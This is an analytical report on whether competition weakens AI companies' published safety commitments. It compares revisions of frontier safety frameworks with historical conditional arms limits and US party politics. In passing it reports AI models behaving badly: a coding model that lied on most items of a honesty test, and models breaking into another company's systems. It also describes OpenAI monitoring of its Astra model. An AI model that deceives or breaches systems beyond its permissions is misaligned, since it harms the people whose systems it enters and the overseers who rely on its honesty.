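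In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) saw the same attitude in the company's October filing to sell shares. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did, and that it was downplaying its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In the filing, Anthropic also presented recursive self-improvement as central to its business and warned that without it the company would lose to its rivals. The delay announced a month later counts against the strongest version of this criticism, because Anthropic did slow down alone. But six weeks is short compared with the years of waiting that the old safeguards might have required. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7 percent after the announcement, so investors don't seem to have considered the delay very costly.

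### Weakening, abandonment or correction

The rewrite weakened the commitment, judging by how the two texts apply to the same model. If Anthropic has a dangerous model, inadequate safeguards and no clear information about its rivals, the old policy requires it to hold back and the new one doesn't.

Whether the change was also a legitimate correction depends on whether Anthropic would have made it without competitors. It might well have replaced its ambiguous thresholds with Risk Reports, because better reporting would help even a company with no rivals. It could also have set more achievable goals for its safety teams. But neither change required giving up the promise to pause. A company with no competitors could wait until an unattainable security standard became attainable.

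In Appendix A, Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model that it can't make safe if the company is clearly ahead of its rivals. It evidently thinks that such a delay is worthwhile in itself and that competition makes it unwise.

Anthropic's withdrawal of the general promise was therefore largely preemptive. The company justified it by the possibility that careful developers would pause while others raced ahead, but said that "this situation has not yet arisen". The 2024 exception already covered much of that situation. Anthropic could have kept the old policy and invoked the exception if a rival's conduct required it, and Karnofsky conceded that this wouldn't obviously have been wrong. He preferred to act early, partly because he thought the old requirements were already distorting the company's plans and risk assessments.

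Anthropic was unusually open about the change. Karnofsky argued that companies weren't planning to take the most demanding measures alone, whether or not the policy changed, and that regulators were better off knowing this. If that was true of Anthropic, its willingness to pause had eroded before February 2026, and the old text had given rivals and the public too much assurance.

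## Whether competition is what weakens the pledges

Anthropic justified withdrawing its promise to pause largely by pointing to what its competitors might do. It is hard to test whether competition weakens pledges in general, because every developer with a safety framework has rivals, which leaves no comparison group. The best available method is to compare the changes developers made with what we would expect to see under each possible cause. By this method, competition explains the loss of the most burdensome promises fairly well, but probably not many of the smaller changes.

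### How much the pledges have weakened

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds, in some cases by making the pledges depend on competitors (WBUR, *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds*, 2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade those four companies and xAI, Mistral, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. No company scored above a C+.

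The review doesn't count how many commitments each company weakened or strengthened, and its grades don't measure erosion. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth even though the reviewers thought it had backslid on pausing. Of the eight companies graded in the previous edition, four got a lower grade this time and one got a higher one, but the institute had added two indicators and a reviewer since then.

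The reviewers relied mostly on what companies chose to publish, and four of the nine companies didn't answer the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) adds that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. These facts matter more for the grades than for the finding about pausing, which anyone can check against the published frameworks.

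Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, does count individual commitments. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks and traced what happened to each commitment:

| Developer | Revisions traced | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2 | 103 | 14 | 48 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind | 2 | 23 | 17 | 19 |
| Meta | 1 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
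| Microsoft | 1 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Naver | 1 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI | 4 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

("Moved" means that the commitment survives only in a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations.)

About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. If additions count as strengthening, the share falls to 48 percent. Neither figure measures how much safety was lost, because dropping a promise to pause counts the same as dropping one item from a list of tests. Language models did much of the coding, and Zhu was the only human who checked it.

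A company that weakens its published commitments may not have weakened its safety practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) points out that a company might improve its internal procedures while simplifying what it publishes, or might have learned that its original commitment was badly calibrated.

### Why low compliance isn't erosion

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight promises that the White House first secured in 2023, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities and protecting model weights. They turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave each company a point for every indicator that its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Scores averaged 53 percent and ranged from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI.

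These scores don't show that any promise weakened over time. A company scores zero on a promise if it never acted on it, or if it acted but didn't publish the evidence. To detect erosion, researchers would have to score the same companies at least twice and look for a drop, such as from 80 to 60 percent, whether or not the company is above average.

The results also fit poorly with a simple theory that competition reduces compliance. The six highest scorers were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, a group that includes the companies competing hardest to build the most capable models. But these six were also among the earlier signatories, and they may publish more about their safety work than the others.

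### What competition would predict

If competition were the main reason developers weaken their promises, they should mostly weaken those that would put them behind their rivals, and keep or add those that are easy to honour. They should also do this most when a rival is close.

The pause pledges fit this pattern. All four companies that weakened them are competing to build leading models, and all four have published fuller frameworks. OpenAI and Anthropic wrote exceptions that depend on rivals' conduct, and Google DeepMind did something similar in 2025. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher quotes Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, as saying the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

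A company's own statement that competition led it to weaken a pledge is weak evidence, since competition is a more flattering reason than profit. The wording of the clauses is somewhat better evidence. If OpenAI had only wanted more freedom to sell its models, it could have written an exception that didn't require it to confirm anything about a rival or to stay more protective than that rival.

Competition explains the smaller changes less well. Naver, a South Korean internet company that isn't among the leading developers, weakened 11 of the 15 existing commitments it changed. Google DeepMind weakened 17 of 24 in its September 2025 revision but only 6 of 16 the following April. Competition hadn't obviously eased between the two revisions, and Stuart Russell, a Future of Life Institute reviewer, thought the race had become more extreme.

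Developers' announcements leave out too much to show whether competition is what weakens the pledges. Among revisions that came with some public explanation, Zhu found that the explanation didn't clearly identify 64 percent of the material changes. The figure was 70 percent for weakenings and 52 percent for strengthenings. Zhu doesn't infer that companies were hiding anything, since the people who write these explanations may simply be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

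### Investors and revenue

A developer that was mainly worried about money would weaken its promises when it needed capital or customers, whether or not a rival was close. Gallagher cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who argued in 2024 that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute described Anthropic's rewrite as a way to show that the company was "open for business".

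This explanation is difficult to separate from competition, because rivals make a delay much more expensive. Suppose a model will earn $10 billion and its developer discounts future income by 10 percent a year. Without rivals, a six-month delay costs the developer about $0.5 billion, since it still makes every sale later. If a rival permanently takes a fifth of its customers during the delay, the cost is about $2.4 billion, which investors might refuse even if they would accept the smaller loss.

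### Pressure from government

Anthropic rewrote its policy during a dispute with the US Department of Defense. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of Anthropic's model, and the company refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and lost the contract. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) dates the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company to around the time of the February rewrite.

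Anthropic kept the limits on weapons and surveillance that the Pentagon objected to, and withdrew a promise to pause that wasn't part of the dispute. If pressure from the Pentagon had caused the rewrite, Anthropic should have given way on those limits. The dispute also can't explain why OpenAI and Google DeepMind had made their own frameworks more dependent on what rivals do a year earlier.

Government may still have had an indirect effect by making restraint less likely to lead to regulation. Gallagher notes that in March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirements for safety frameworks. But the government has sometimes imposed restraint itself. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June the Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release.

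### Thresholds that proved hard to measure

If measurement were a developer's only problem, it would likely replace the faulty test and keep the protective step tied to it. Anthropic had trouble interpreting its biology tests, but it gave up its general promise to pause as well as the thresholds. Zhu found 480 changes across all seven developers, of which only 69 were to triggers and thresholds, though some of the others were to test methods.

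Some of the new thresholds are also harder to measure than the old ones. One Google DeepMind threshold used to cover models that could substantially accelerate AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The revised version refers only to "historical rates", although Google's announcement described its capability levels as sharper. The old figure may have been difficult to apply, but without it outsiders have less to check.

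xAI's conduct suggests that a clear threshold isn't enough either. Gallagher, writing for the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' safety policies, reports that in August 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

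Unclear thresholds probably matter most when a developer already has a reason to avoid the required step. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated High in cybersecurity. Gallagher thinks the High rating should have triggered safeguards against the model pursuing unintended goals. OpenAI replied that its framework was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside critics thought the wording was clear, but no independent party had the authority to settle the question before the release.

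### Promises that had never cost anything

Another possibility is that some promises lasted only because nothing had tested them. Developers would then keep a promise while its condition was far from being met and drop it as the condition got closer, whatever their rivals were doing.

Some commitments require so little that a developer can keep them indefinitely. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) analyses what OpenAI's policy permits rather than what it appears to promise, and concludes that the policy requests some safety measures but makes none mandatory. If so, OpenAI's compliance with the framework is weak evidence of restraint.

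The White House study gives some support to this explanation. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, probably one of the more expensive promises. They averaged 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. But some of those companies mostly don't develop models, so they may have had few weights to protect, and others may have kept their security practices secret.

When a rival is close, we'd expect a developer to break its promise to pause whether the cause is competition or the developer never meant the promise seriously. The predictions differ when a developer is far ahead and its model becomes dangerous. If competition is the problem, we'd expect the developer to keep its promise, since it could wait without losing the lead, but a developer that never meant it would drop it anyway. Anthropic now promises to delay in that situation, but this hasn't clearly happened yet, so nobody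 knows which prediction is right.

### Promises kept at a cost

Developers have sometimes taken on safety work that their rivals hadn't. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 although it hadn't established that the model was dangerous enough to need them. At the time, xAI had only a draft framework made up largely of placeholders, and it didn't publish a fuller one until August. Anthropic's safeguards took work from many teams, but the company could still release the model with them in place. Also in May, Anthropic narrowed the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to stop.

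OpenAI's response to Astra in August 2026 was more expensive, because it interrupted training. Press accounts differ on whether the model had reached the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and on what OpenAI paused. Voss, for example, writes that OpenAI paused its largest run after cybersecurity researchers rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's own statements show that its assessment changed over the month:

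- On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, from internal tests and expert assessments.
- On 18 August, OpenAI described preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the threshold.
- By 1 September, OpenAI was describing Astra as the first model it planned to release that did meet the threshold, according to Fortune (2026).

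Gonzales (2026) explains in *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* that the two-week pause in training was separate from the hold on OpenAI's largest planned run. Both affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI restarted the largest run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, but kept holding back some smaller experimental runs.

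OpenAI also accepted the ongoing expense of its new monitoring, which has covered all of Astra's work with software tools since 7 August. Constantin reports that the monitoring is meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and that OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on all its most capable models.

OpenAI did all this without waiting for a rival to do the same, so competition doesn't always prevent a developer from keeping a demanding commitment. But it released Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first warning, whereas Anthropic's old policy might have required a pause that could have lasted years. A developer can probably make up a few weeks, but it could lose its place among the leaders if it waited years. Competition may therefore matter mainly because it limits how long a developer is willing to wait.

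OpenAI would have had good reason to tighten its controls even if it had never published a safety framework. Its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in July, and another breach could have brought lawsuits and driven away customers.

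## What happened to conditional arms limits

AI developers have made conditional safety commitments only since 2023, so there is little evidence of how well such promises last. Governments have made conditional promises about weapons for roughly a century, often agreeing to hold back as long as their rivals did. Some lasted decades and others a few weeks. Historians can now read many of the secret papers behind the older cases and compare a government's stated reasons for dropping a restraint with what it knew or planned at the time.

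### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain carried out 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere between 1953 and 1958. Public alarm about fallout put them under growing pressure to stop, according to the National Security Archive (2003), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents. The Soviet Union announced a halt in March 1958. That August, after scientists from both sides had reported on how to monitor a ban, President Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, "unless testing is resumed by the Soviet Union" (*Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, 1958). He would extend the suspension each year only if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

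The Soviet Union failed to meet the condition in the first week. All three countries had rushed through a last round of tests in September and October. The United States and Britain stopped when negotiations opened on 31 October, but the Soviet Union kept testing at another site. Eisenhower (1958) declared in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this released the United States from its offer, but that it would continue not to test for the time being and would reconsider if the Soviet Union didn't soon stop. The Soviet Union stopped, and the moratorium lasted almost three years. Strict tit-for-tat would have ended it in November 1958. Eisenhower's response was closer to the more forgiving version that Molander recommended.

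In August 1959, the United States and Britain extended their suspensions to the end of the year. The Soviet Union then promised not to test unless the "Western Powers" did, according to *Atom Tests* (1959) in New Zealand's The Press. Time observed that the United States now had to either test first and accept the propaganda loss or leave the suspension in place. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) let the American pledge expire on 31 December and called the country free to resume testing. The United States still didn't test, but it now promised only to announce any tests in advance.

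It was unclear whether the Soviet condition covered France, which wasn't a party to the negotiations and exploded its first bomb in the Sahara in February 1960. If France counted as a Western power, the Soviet Union was free to resume testing from that day, but it didn't. In May 1961, the Soviet delegate threatened that his country would resume if France or any other Western power tested again, according to The Press' *Test Ban Talks* (1961). He argued that Britain and the United States benefited from the French results, which both denied. France had finished its first atmospheric series three weeks before this threat, according to a document in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights group. The American delegate later replied that France had not tested since the threat, according to an ICAAD chronology.

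The Soviet Union resumed testing anyway on 1 September 1961, and conducted more than 40 tests in two months. A week after the first test, the CIA's *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961) assessed Soviet motives. Soviet leaders had probably expected the United States to test first, which would have let them follow and blame Washington. By July or August it was clear that the United States had not decided to test, so they went ahead without that excuse. Their military wanted tests, most urgently for missile defence, and they wanted to intimidate the West in the crisis over Berlin. They had been preparing test sites for many months.

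This was only an estimate by a rival's intelligence agencies, but if it is right, the moratorium did not collapse through the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. The Soviet Union stopped holding back even though the American defection it had expected never came. In a letter to the philosopher Bertrand Russell that October, summarised in the Russell Archives' *BRACERS Record Detail for 65332*, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said the tests were necessary because NATO was sharply intensifying its military preparations. He did not rely mainly on the condition he had set in 1959.

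The American response was limited at first. Kennedy (1961) ordered underground tests, which would produce no fallout, and kept open for four days an offer to ban tests that produced fallout. Khrushchev rejected the offer. In a March 1962 speech, Kennedy announced atmospheric tests for late April but promised to cancel them if the Soviet Union signed a treaty with inspections before then (White House, *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament*, 1962). His escalation was still conditional, but the two countries together carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, nearly all in the 16 months after the moratorium ended. That is almost four times the average rate from 1953 to 1958, although the earlier figure leaves out underground tests.

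Kennedy also said he would "never" again offer "an uninspected moratorium" because the United States could not keep its best scientists and large laboratories on standby in case another country broke an agreement. The United States knew about the Soviet tests at once, but it needed almost eight months to resume its own tests in the atmosphere. In the repeated game, such a delay weakens restraint as much as slow detection does.

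Breaking the nuclear testing moratorium did hurt the Soviet Union diplomatically. *Memorandum from Battle to Bundy, April 27*, a 1962 State Department memo, reported that key non-aligned countries reacted more mildly than expected to the American tests, partly because Moscow had tested first. But Soviet leaders had expected some criticism and tested anyway.

### The narrower treaty that lasted

Negotiators had spent years trying to ban all nuclear tests. In 1958, scientists concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions down to one kiloton and 90 percent of underground explosions down to five kilotons. But according to *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a declassified history by the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the United States thought seismic signals alone couldn't always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted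 to inspect some suspicious events on site.

By early 1963, the United States had come down from 20 inspections a year to between 8 and 10, and Kennedy was willing to consider 5 or 6. Khrushchev had suggested 2 or 3, but the main obstacle was what inspectors might see. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". AI developers have a similar difficulty when proving their restraint would reveal their capabilities.

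In August 1963, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up on banning underground tests and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each side could detect from outside the other's territory. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had opposed a full ban, accepted the treaty on condition that the United States kept testing underground and improved its monitoring. The Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

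The treaty restrained the arms race much less than a full ban would have. The superpowers routinely tested underground, and France and China refused to sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. But the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped their atmospheric tests. This was a large gain for public health, since one study tentatively linked fallout from 1950s tests to more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

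### Escalator clauses in the naval treaties

The test moratorium had no agreed procedure for responding when a rival broke the limits, but two earlier naval treaties did. In the London treaty of 1930 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*), five powers set out to reduce the dangers and expense of competitive shipbuilding, but only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted its main limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Britain therefore feared having to face new French and Italian ships with a fleet it had promised not to enlarge.

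Article 21, the "escalator clause", let any of the three powers build beyond its limits if it thought that an outsider's new ships materially affected its security. It had to tell the other two how much more it needed and why, and they could then make proportionate increases of their own. Each country judged its own security, so the others couldn't veto an increase. The clause could also spread a buildup from one country to another. If France built more submarines, Britain could respond with more destroyers, and Japan could then add destroyers too, although it had little to fear from France.

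When the powers met again in London in 1935, Japan wanted a fleet as large as the American or British one, and it left the conference in January 1936 when the others refused. The United States, Britain and France signed a new treaty in March, reproduced in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*. It limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to 14 inches, and it included two ways of dealing with countries outside the treaty.

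The limit on gun size would rise automatically from 14 to 16 inches if any of the powers that had signed the first naval treaty, in 1922, did not accept the lower limit by 1 April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. The United States then chose 16-inch guns for its next battleships. Britain had followed the lower limit before it knew whether its rivals would accept it, and it kept the 14-inch guns it had already ordered for its own.

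The treaty's limit on ship size did not rise automatically; the signatories negotiated the increase later, according to the naval history site Navy General Board. If a country outside the treaty built a ship above the limits, a signatory could depart from them as far as it thought necessary, but had to notify the others and consult them on keeping the departures small. In early 1938, the three signatories asked Japan whether it was building battleships of more than 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to say. The signatories invoked the clause in March and agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons in June.

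The signatories were right to suspect Japan, which had secretly begun building the *Yamato* the previous November, with 18-inch guns and a displacement of more than 60,000 tons. But they didn't know the ship's size, and acted because Japan stayed silent. OpenAI's similar clause requires rigorous confirmation that a rival has weaker safeguards. Three governments with intelligence services could not have met that standard for a ship in a guarded dockyard.

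The clauses did restrain the arms race among the three countries that had signed. They could have abandoned their limit, but instead they raised it by 29 percent, together and openly. Britain announced that it would stay at 40,000 tons for the time being. Without an escape clause, Britain and the United States might not have accepted any limit while Japan stayed outside the treaty.

But the clauses did nothing to restrain Japan, which preferred an open race to a treaty that would keep its fleet smaller. They also allowed the limits only to rise. Neither clause required the signatories to return to smaller ships or guns if Japan changed its mind, and battleships already built would have been hard to make smaller. The war suspended the treaty in 1939, so nobody knows whether the signatories would have kept to 45,000 tons once they learned the *Yamato*'s real size.

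### Intermediate-range missiles

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union gave up all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. They destroyed more than 2,600, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Russia exits nuclear treaty with U.S* (2025). Inspectors from each side visited the other's bases and factories until 2001, when the 13 years of inspections allowed by the treaty ended.

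From 2014, the United States accused Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty. Russia denied that the cruise missile in question could fly farther than 500 kilometres, and neither side had a right to inspections that might have settled the matter. In December 2018, the United States gave Russia 60 days to return to compliance, and it left the treaty in August 2019. The withdrawal was conditional on paper, since Russia could have stopped it by destroying the missiles. But the United States had another reason to leave that Russia could not remove, because the treaty didn't bind China.

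Vladimir Putin then announced a moratorium under which Russia would not deploy intermediate-range missiles in "any given region" until American ones "are deployed there", as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*. The Moscow Times' *Russia Ends Voluntary Ban on Intermediate-Range Missile Deployments* (2025) adds that Russia asked NATO countries to make a reciprocal promise. They declined because they believed Russia had already deployed the missile they were complaining about. If they were right, Russia was asking them to match a restraint that it wasn't keeping.

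Russia ended the moratorium on 4 August 2025. Its foreign ministry said the situation was "developing towards the actual deployment" of American missiles in Europe and the Asia-Pacific, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia abandons moratorium on deployment of short intermediate range missiles*. Russia had some grounds for this claim in Asia, since the United States had sent a launcher to the Philippines for an exercise in 2024 and left it there. The European deployments it cited were still only planned. Millennium Post's *Russia says it no longer will abide by its self-imposed moratorium* (2025) reports that the ministry pointed to American deployments in Germany due to start the next year.

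Russia was therefore still bound in Europe by the terms of its own moratorium, and dropping the restraint there was preemptive abandonment. Russia could reply that the American plans were public and had a date, which is much better evidence than a rumour. But the moratorium had never stopped Russia from preparing. It fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024, nine months before it declared itself free to deploy such weapons. The Soviet Union had also prepared its test sites while the test moratorium was still in force. Both moratoriums covered only the last step, deployment or testing, so each country could prepare for that step without breaking its promise.

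The limits on longer-range weapons now have a similar weakness. The New START treaty, signed in 2010, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspections stopped in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. In September 2025, Putin offered to keep to the limits for a year after the treaty ended if the United States did the same. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a formal agreement to keep to them. A few days later, Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, told parliament that Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

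That left the limits dependent on each side's guess about the other. Satellites can count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside each missile. Either country could add warheads from storage, and its rival might take a long time to find out.

### Submarines, bombing and gas in the Second World War

In the test moratorium and the missile dispute, the parties argued about whether a breach had happened. Britain and Germany seldom had that problem in the Second World War, because a sunken liner or a bombed city was obvious. But neither could tell whether the other government had intended the attack.

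In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, Legro (1994) compares three restraints that both countries wanted to keep when the war began. They had agreed not to sink merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people on board, not to bomb undefended civilians and cities, and not to use poison gas first. Accidents tested all three, but only the restraint on gas survived.

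Hitler ordered his submarines to follow the rules on submarine warfare because he hoped to avoid a wider war with Britain and the United States. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, a German captain torpedoed the passenger liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Britain believed the attack was deliberate and adopted defensive measures, some of which went against the spirit of the rules. German submariners then cited those measures to argue for unrestricted attacks, and by October German submarine attacks against Britain were largely unrestricted. That December, a British submarine found the German liner *Bremen* at close range, surfaced and ordered it to stop, as the rules required. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the British captain could legally have sunk it.

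British aircraft bombed the German city of Mönchengladbach on the night of 11 May 1940, possibly by accident, and the government approved a bombing campaign four days later. Germany had made its restraint conditional on Britain's, yet it didn't retaliate in kind. On 24 August, twelve German bombers missed their targets and hit London, killing four people. Churchill sent about 100 bombers to Berlin the next day. He had reason to suspect the Germans had hit London by mistake, and he had asked in July about being ready to bomb Berlin by 1 September, so the London raid seems to have been an opportunity to bomb Berlin more than the cause.

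Polish forces used mustard gas against German troops in 1939, and the German army assumed that the Polish high command hadn't ordered it. In December 1943, German bombers hit an American ship at Bari in Italy that was carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The disaster killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, and the Allies tried to cover it up. At Anzio, a German shell released gas from an Allied depot, and it drifted towards the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

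Legro explains the pattern by military culture, meaning each service's beliefs about the right way to fight. Germany's submarine force had trained to attack trade aggressively, while Britain's navy thought battleships decided wars and gave its submarines little to do against merchant ships. Britain's air force believed that bombing could break an enemy's morale, while Germany's mainly supported the army. Neither army liked gas. Officers treated an accident as proof of the enemy's intentions if it involved a weapon their service wanted to use, and played it down if it involved one they disliked.

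Legro scores the culture theory against three others on seven incidents, and it fits all seven. The usual view of organisations, that all militaries push for escalation in war, fits three. The other two theories, one attributing escalation to the confusion of battle and the other to each side's fear of being attacked first, each fit two of the six incidents for which they make a clear prediction. But Legro himself judged both the cultures and the outcomes, the incidents involve only two countries, and the comparison doesn't score deterrence.

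Deterrence is the obvious alternative explanation for restraint with gas. Each side had large stocks and knew that the other could reply in kind. British commanders played down reports of Japanese gas attacks in China in 1942 because they feared that retaliating would bring gas to India. Japan was using gas against an enemy that could hardly reply in kind, as deterrence would predict. Legro replies that the British chiefs still refused to accept the evidence in 1944, when India was no longer at risk. Fear of retaliation also failed to protect cities, although both countries could bomb them.

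Another explanation is that gas wasn't useful. But after tests in 1939 the British judged it "a potential weapon of great value", and the head of German chemical warfare thought it gave a prepared attacker the advantage. Its usefulness depended on the plan, however, and gas would have slowed the fast armoured advances on which Germany relied, because it contaminates ground and clogs supply lines. Legro counts this poor fit with German plans as a matter of culture, though a commander with no particular beliefs could also have concluded that gas would get in the way.

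The cultural explanation is more convincing where a service ignored a weapon that suited its situation. Until the late 1930s, the British navy expected to fight Japan, an island nation that depended on trade, and couldn't afford enough battleships for the Pacific, yet it didn't seriously consider a submarine blockade. The most plausible account of gas combines all three explanations. Deterrence gave both governments a reason not to use gas, and officers who saw little use for it did not want to treat an accident as an excuse to start.

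If Legro is even partly right, a developer's response to a rival will depend on what its staff already want to do. A company that values fast releases is more likely to treat a rival's surprisingly strong model as proof that the rival skipped safety tests.

### What separated the limits that lasted

The longest-lasting restraints had something in common besides detection. The countries that kept them could get much of the same benefit in another way:

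| Restraint | Could rivals detect a breach? | Was there a substitute? | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nuclear tests (1958) | Not small underground ones | No | Almost 3 years |
| Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water (1963) | Yes | Yes, underground tests | Decades |
| Battleships (1936) | Not reliably during construction | No | About 1 year for guns, 2 for size |
| INF Treaty (1987) | Yes, until inspections ended in 2001 | Yes, missiles on ships and aircraft | 32 years |
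| Russia's missile moratorium (2019) | Only partly | Yes, missiles on ships and aircraft | 6 years |
| Submarine attacks on merchant ships (1939) | Yes | Not for Germany | Weeks |
| Bombing of cities (1939) | Yes | More for Germany than for Britain | Less than a year |
| Gas (1939) | Yes | Yes, explosives and incendiaries | The whole war |

Detection seems to help limits last. The INF Treaty and the moratorium that followed covered the same kind of missile, but the treaty, which had inspections for its first 13 years, lasted more than five times as long. Still, the submarine and bombing rules collapsed even though everyone could see the breaches. Restraint was much easier when states had a substitute. In 1944, the British air force preferred to fill its bombers with explosives rather than gas, and after 1963 the superpowers could keep developing warheads by testing underground.

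This is discouraging for promises to pause AI development, because a developer that stops training has no other way to get a more capable model. It is more encouraging for narrower safeguards, since a company that blocks help with biological weapons can still sell almost everything else its model does.

How governments handled the first incident also mattered. Eisenhower overlooked the late Soviet tests in 1958, and German and Allied officers accepted that gas releases were accidents. After the *Athenia* and the raid on London, the injured side assumed the violation was deliberate, or claimed to. Tolerance is harmful if the rival is cheating, but in 1958 it gained almost three years without tests.

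Exact conditions did not reliably determine when states abandoned a restraint. The Soviet Union in 1961 and Russia in 2025 both abandoned restraints before their conditions had clearly been met, and the United States in 1958 kept one after its condition had failed. Because the conditions were written down, outsiders could see that these decisions did not match them. Eight restraints are thin evidence, and several of these features tend to occur together, so the cases can't show how much each feature contributed.

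### Where companies differ from states

Some differences make restraint harder for AI companies. Two or three governments dominated most of these cases, and even then France, China and Japan caused trouble from outside. More than a dozen companies develop advanced AI, and more can join them. A nuclear explosion or a battleship is also much easier to detect than a training run in an ordinary data centre. Battleships took years to build, which gave rivals time to respond, whereas a developer can finish a new model in months.

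Companies can also fail. Britain remained a state when its battleships had smaller guns than America's, but a developer that falls behind may lose its investors and staff, leaving it unable to retaliate or resume competing. Kennedy's complaint that laboratories can't stay ready indefinitely is even more true of a company, since a rival can hire its researchers while they wait.

Legro points out that armed forces have no domestic competitors to correct their mistaken beliefs. Culture might therefore matter less in companies, because a developer that misjudges its market will find out quickly. But Legro took the idea of organisational culture largely from research on business, and many large companies have failed to adapt when their markets changed. Competition also corrects mistakes about what customers want much faster than mistakes about how dangerous a model is.

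The most important difference between companies and states is that a government can require the developers within its borders to admit inspectors, and can fine them or stop a release if they refuse. No authority could force the Soviet Union to accept inspectors or Japan to reveal the size of its ships. Because a government can enforce their commitments, companies in the same country don't have to rely on threatening to match a rival's defection, though companies in rival countries may have little else.

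## Conditional restraint between political parties

American political parties share a constitution, courts and voters, yet they have dropped several long-standing restraints towards each other since 2013. The party that dropped a restraint usually argued that the other had moved first or was about to. Because bills and votes are public, outsiders can check whether the rival had done what it was accused of, and sometimes on which day.

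### Texas's map and California's threat

States normally redraw their US House districts once a decade, after the census, and before 2025 they rarely did so sooner unless a court ordered it. The party in control often gerrymanders, drawing the lines so that the same votes win it more seats. In July 2025, President Trump pressed Texas to redraw its districts early to protect the Republicans' slim House majority. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), Governor Greg Abbott and the state's members of Congress resisted at first. Republicans then proposed a map designed to win 30 of the state's 38 seats, five more than they held.

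California's governor, Gavin Newsom, threatened to take five seats from Republicans in return. This was harder because an independent commission draws California's districts, and only voters could override it, by amending the state constitution. WRTV quotes a letter in which Newsom told Trump that if other states called off their plans, "we will happily do the same". Trump had less than two days to reply, according to Common Dreams, and didn't accept the offer.

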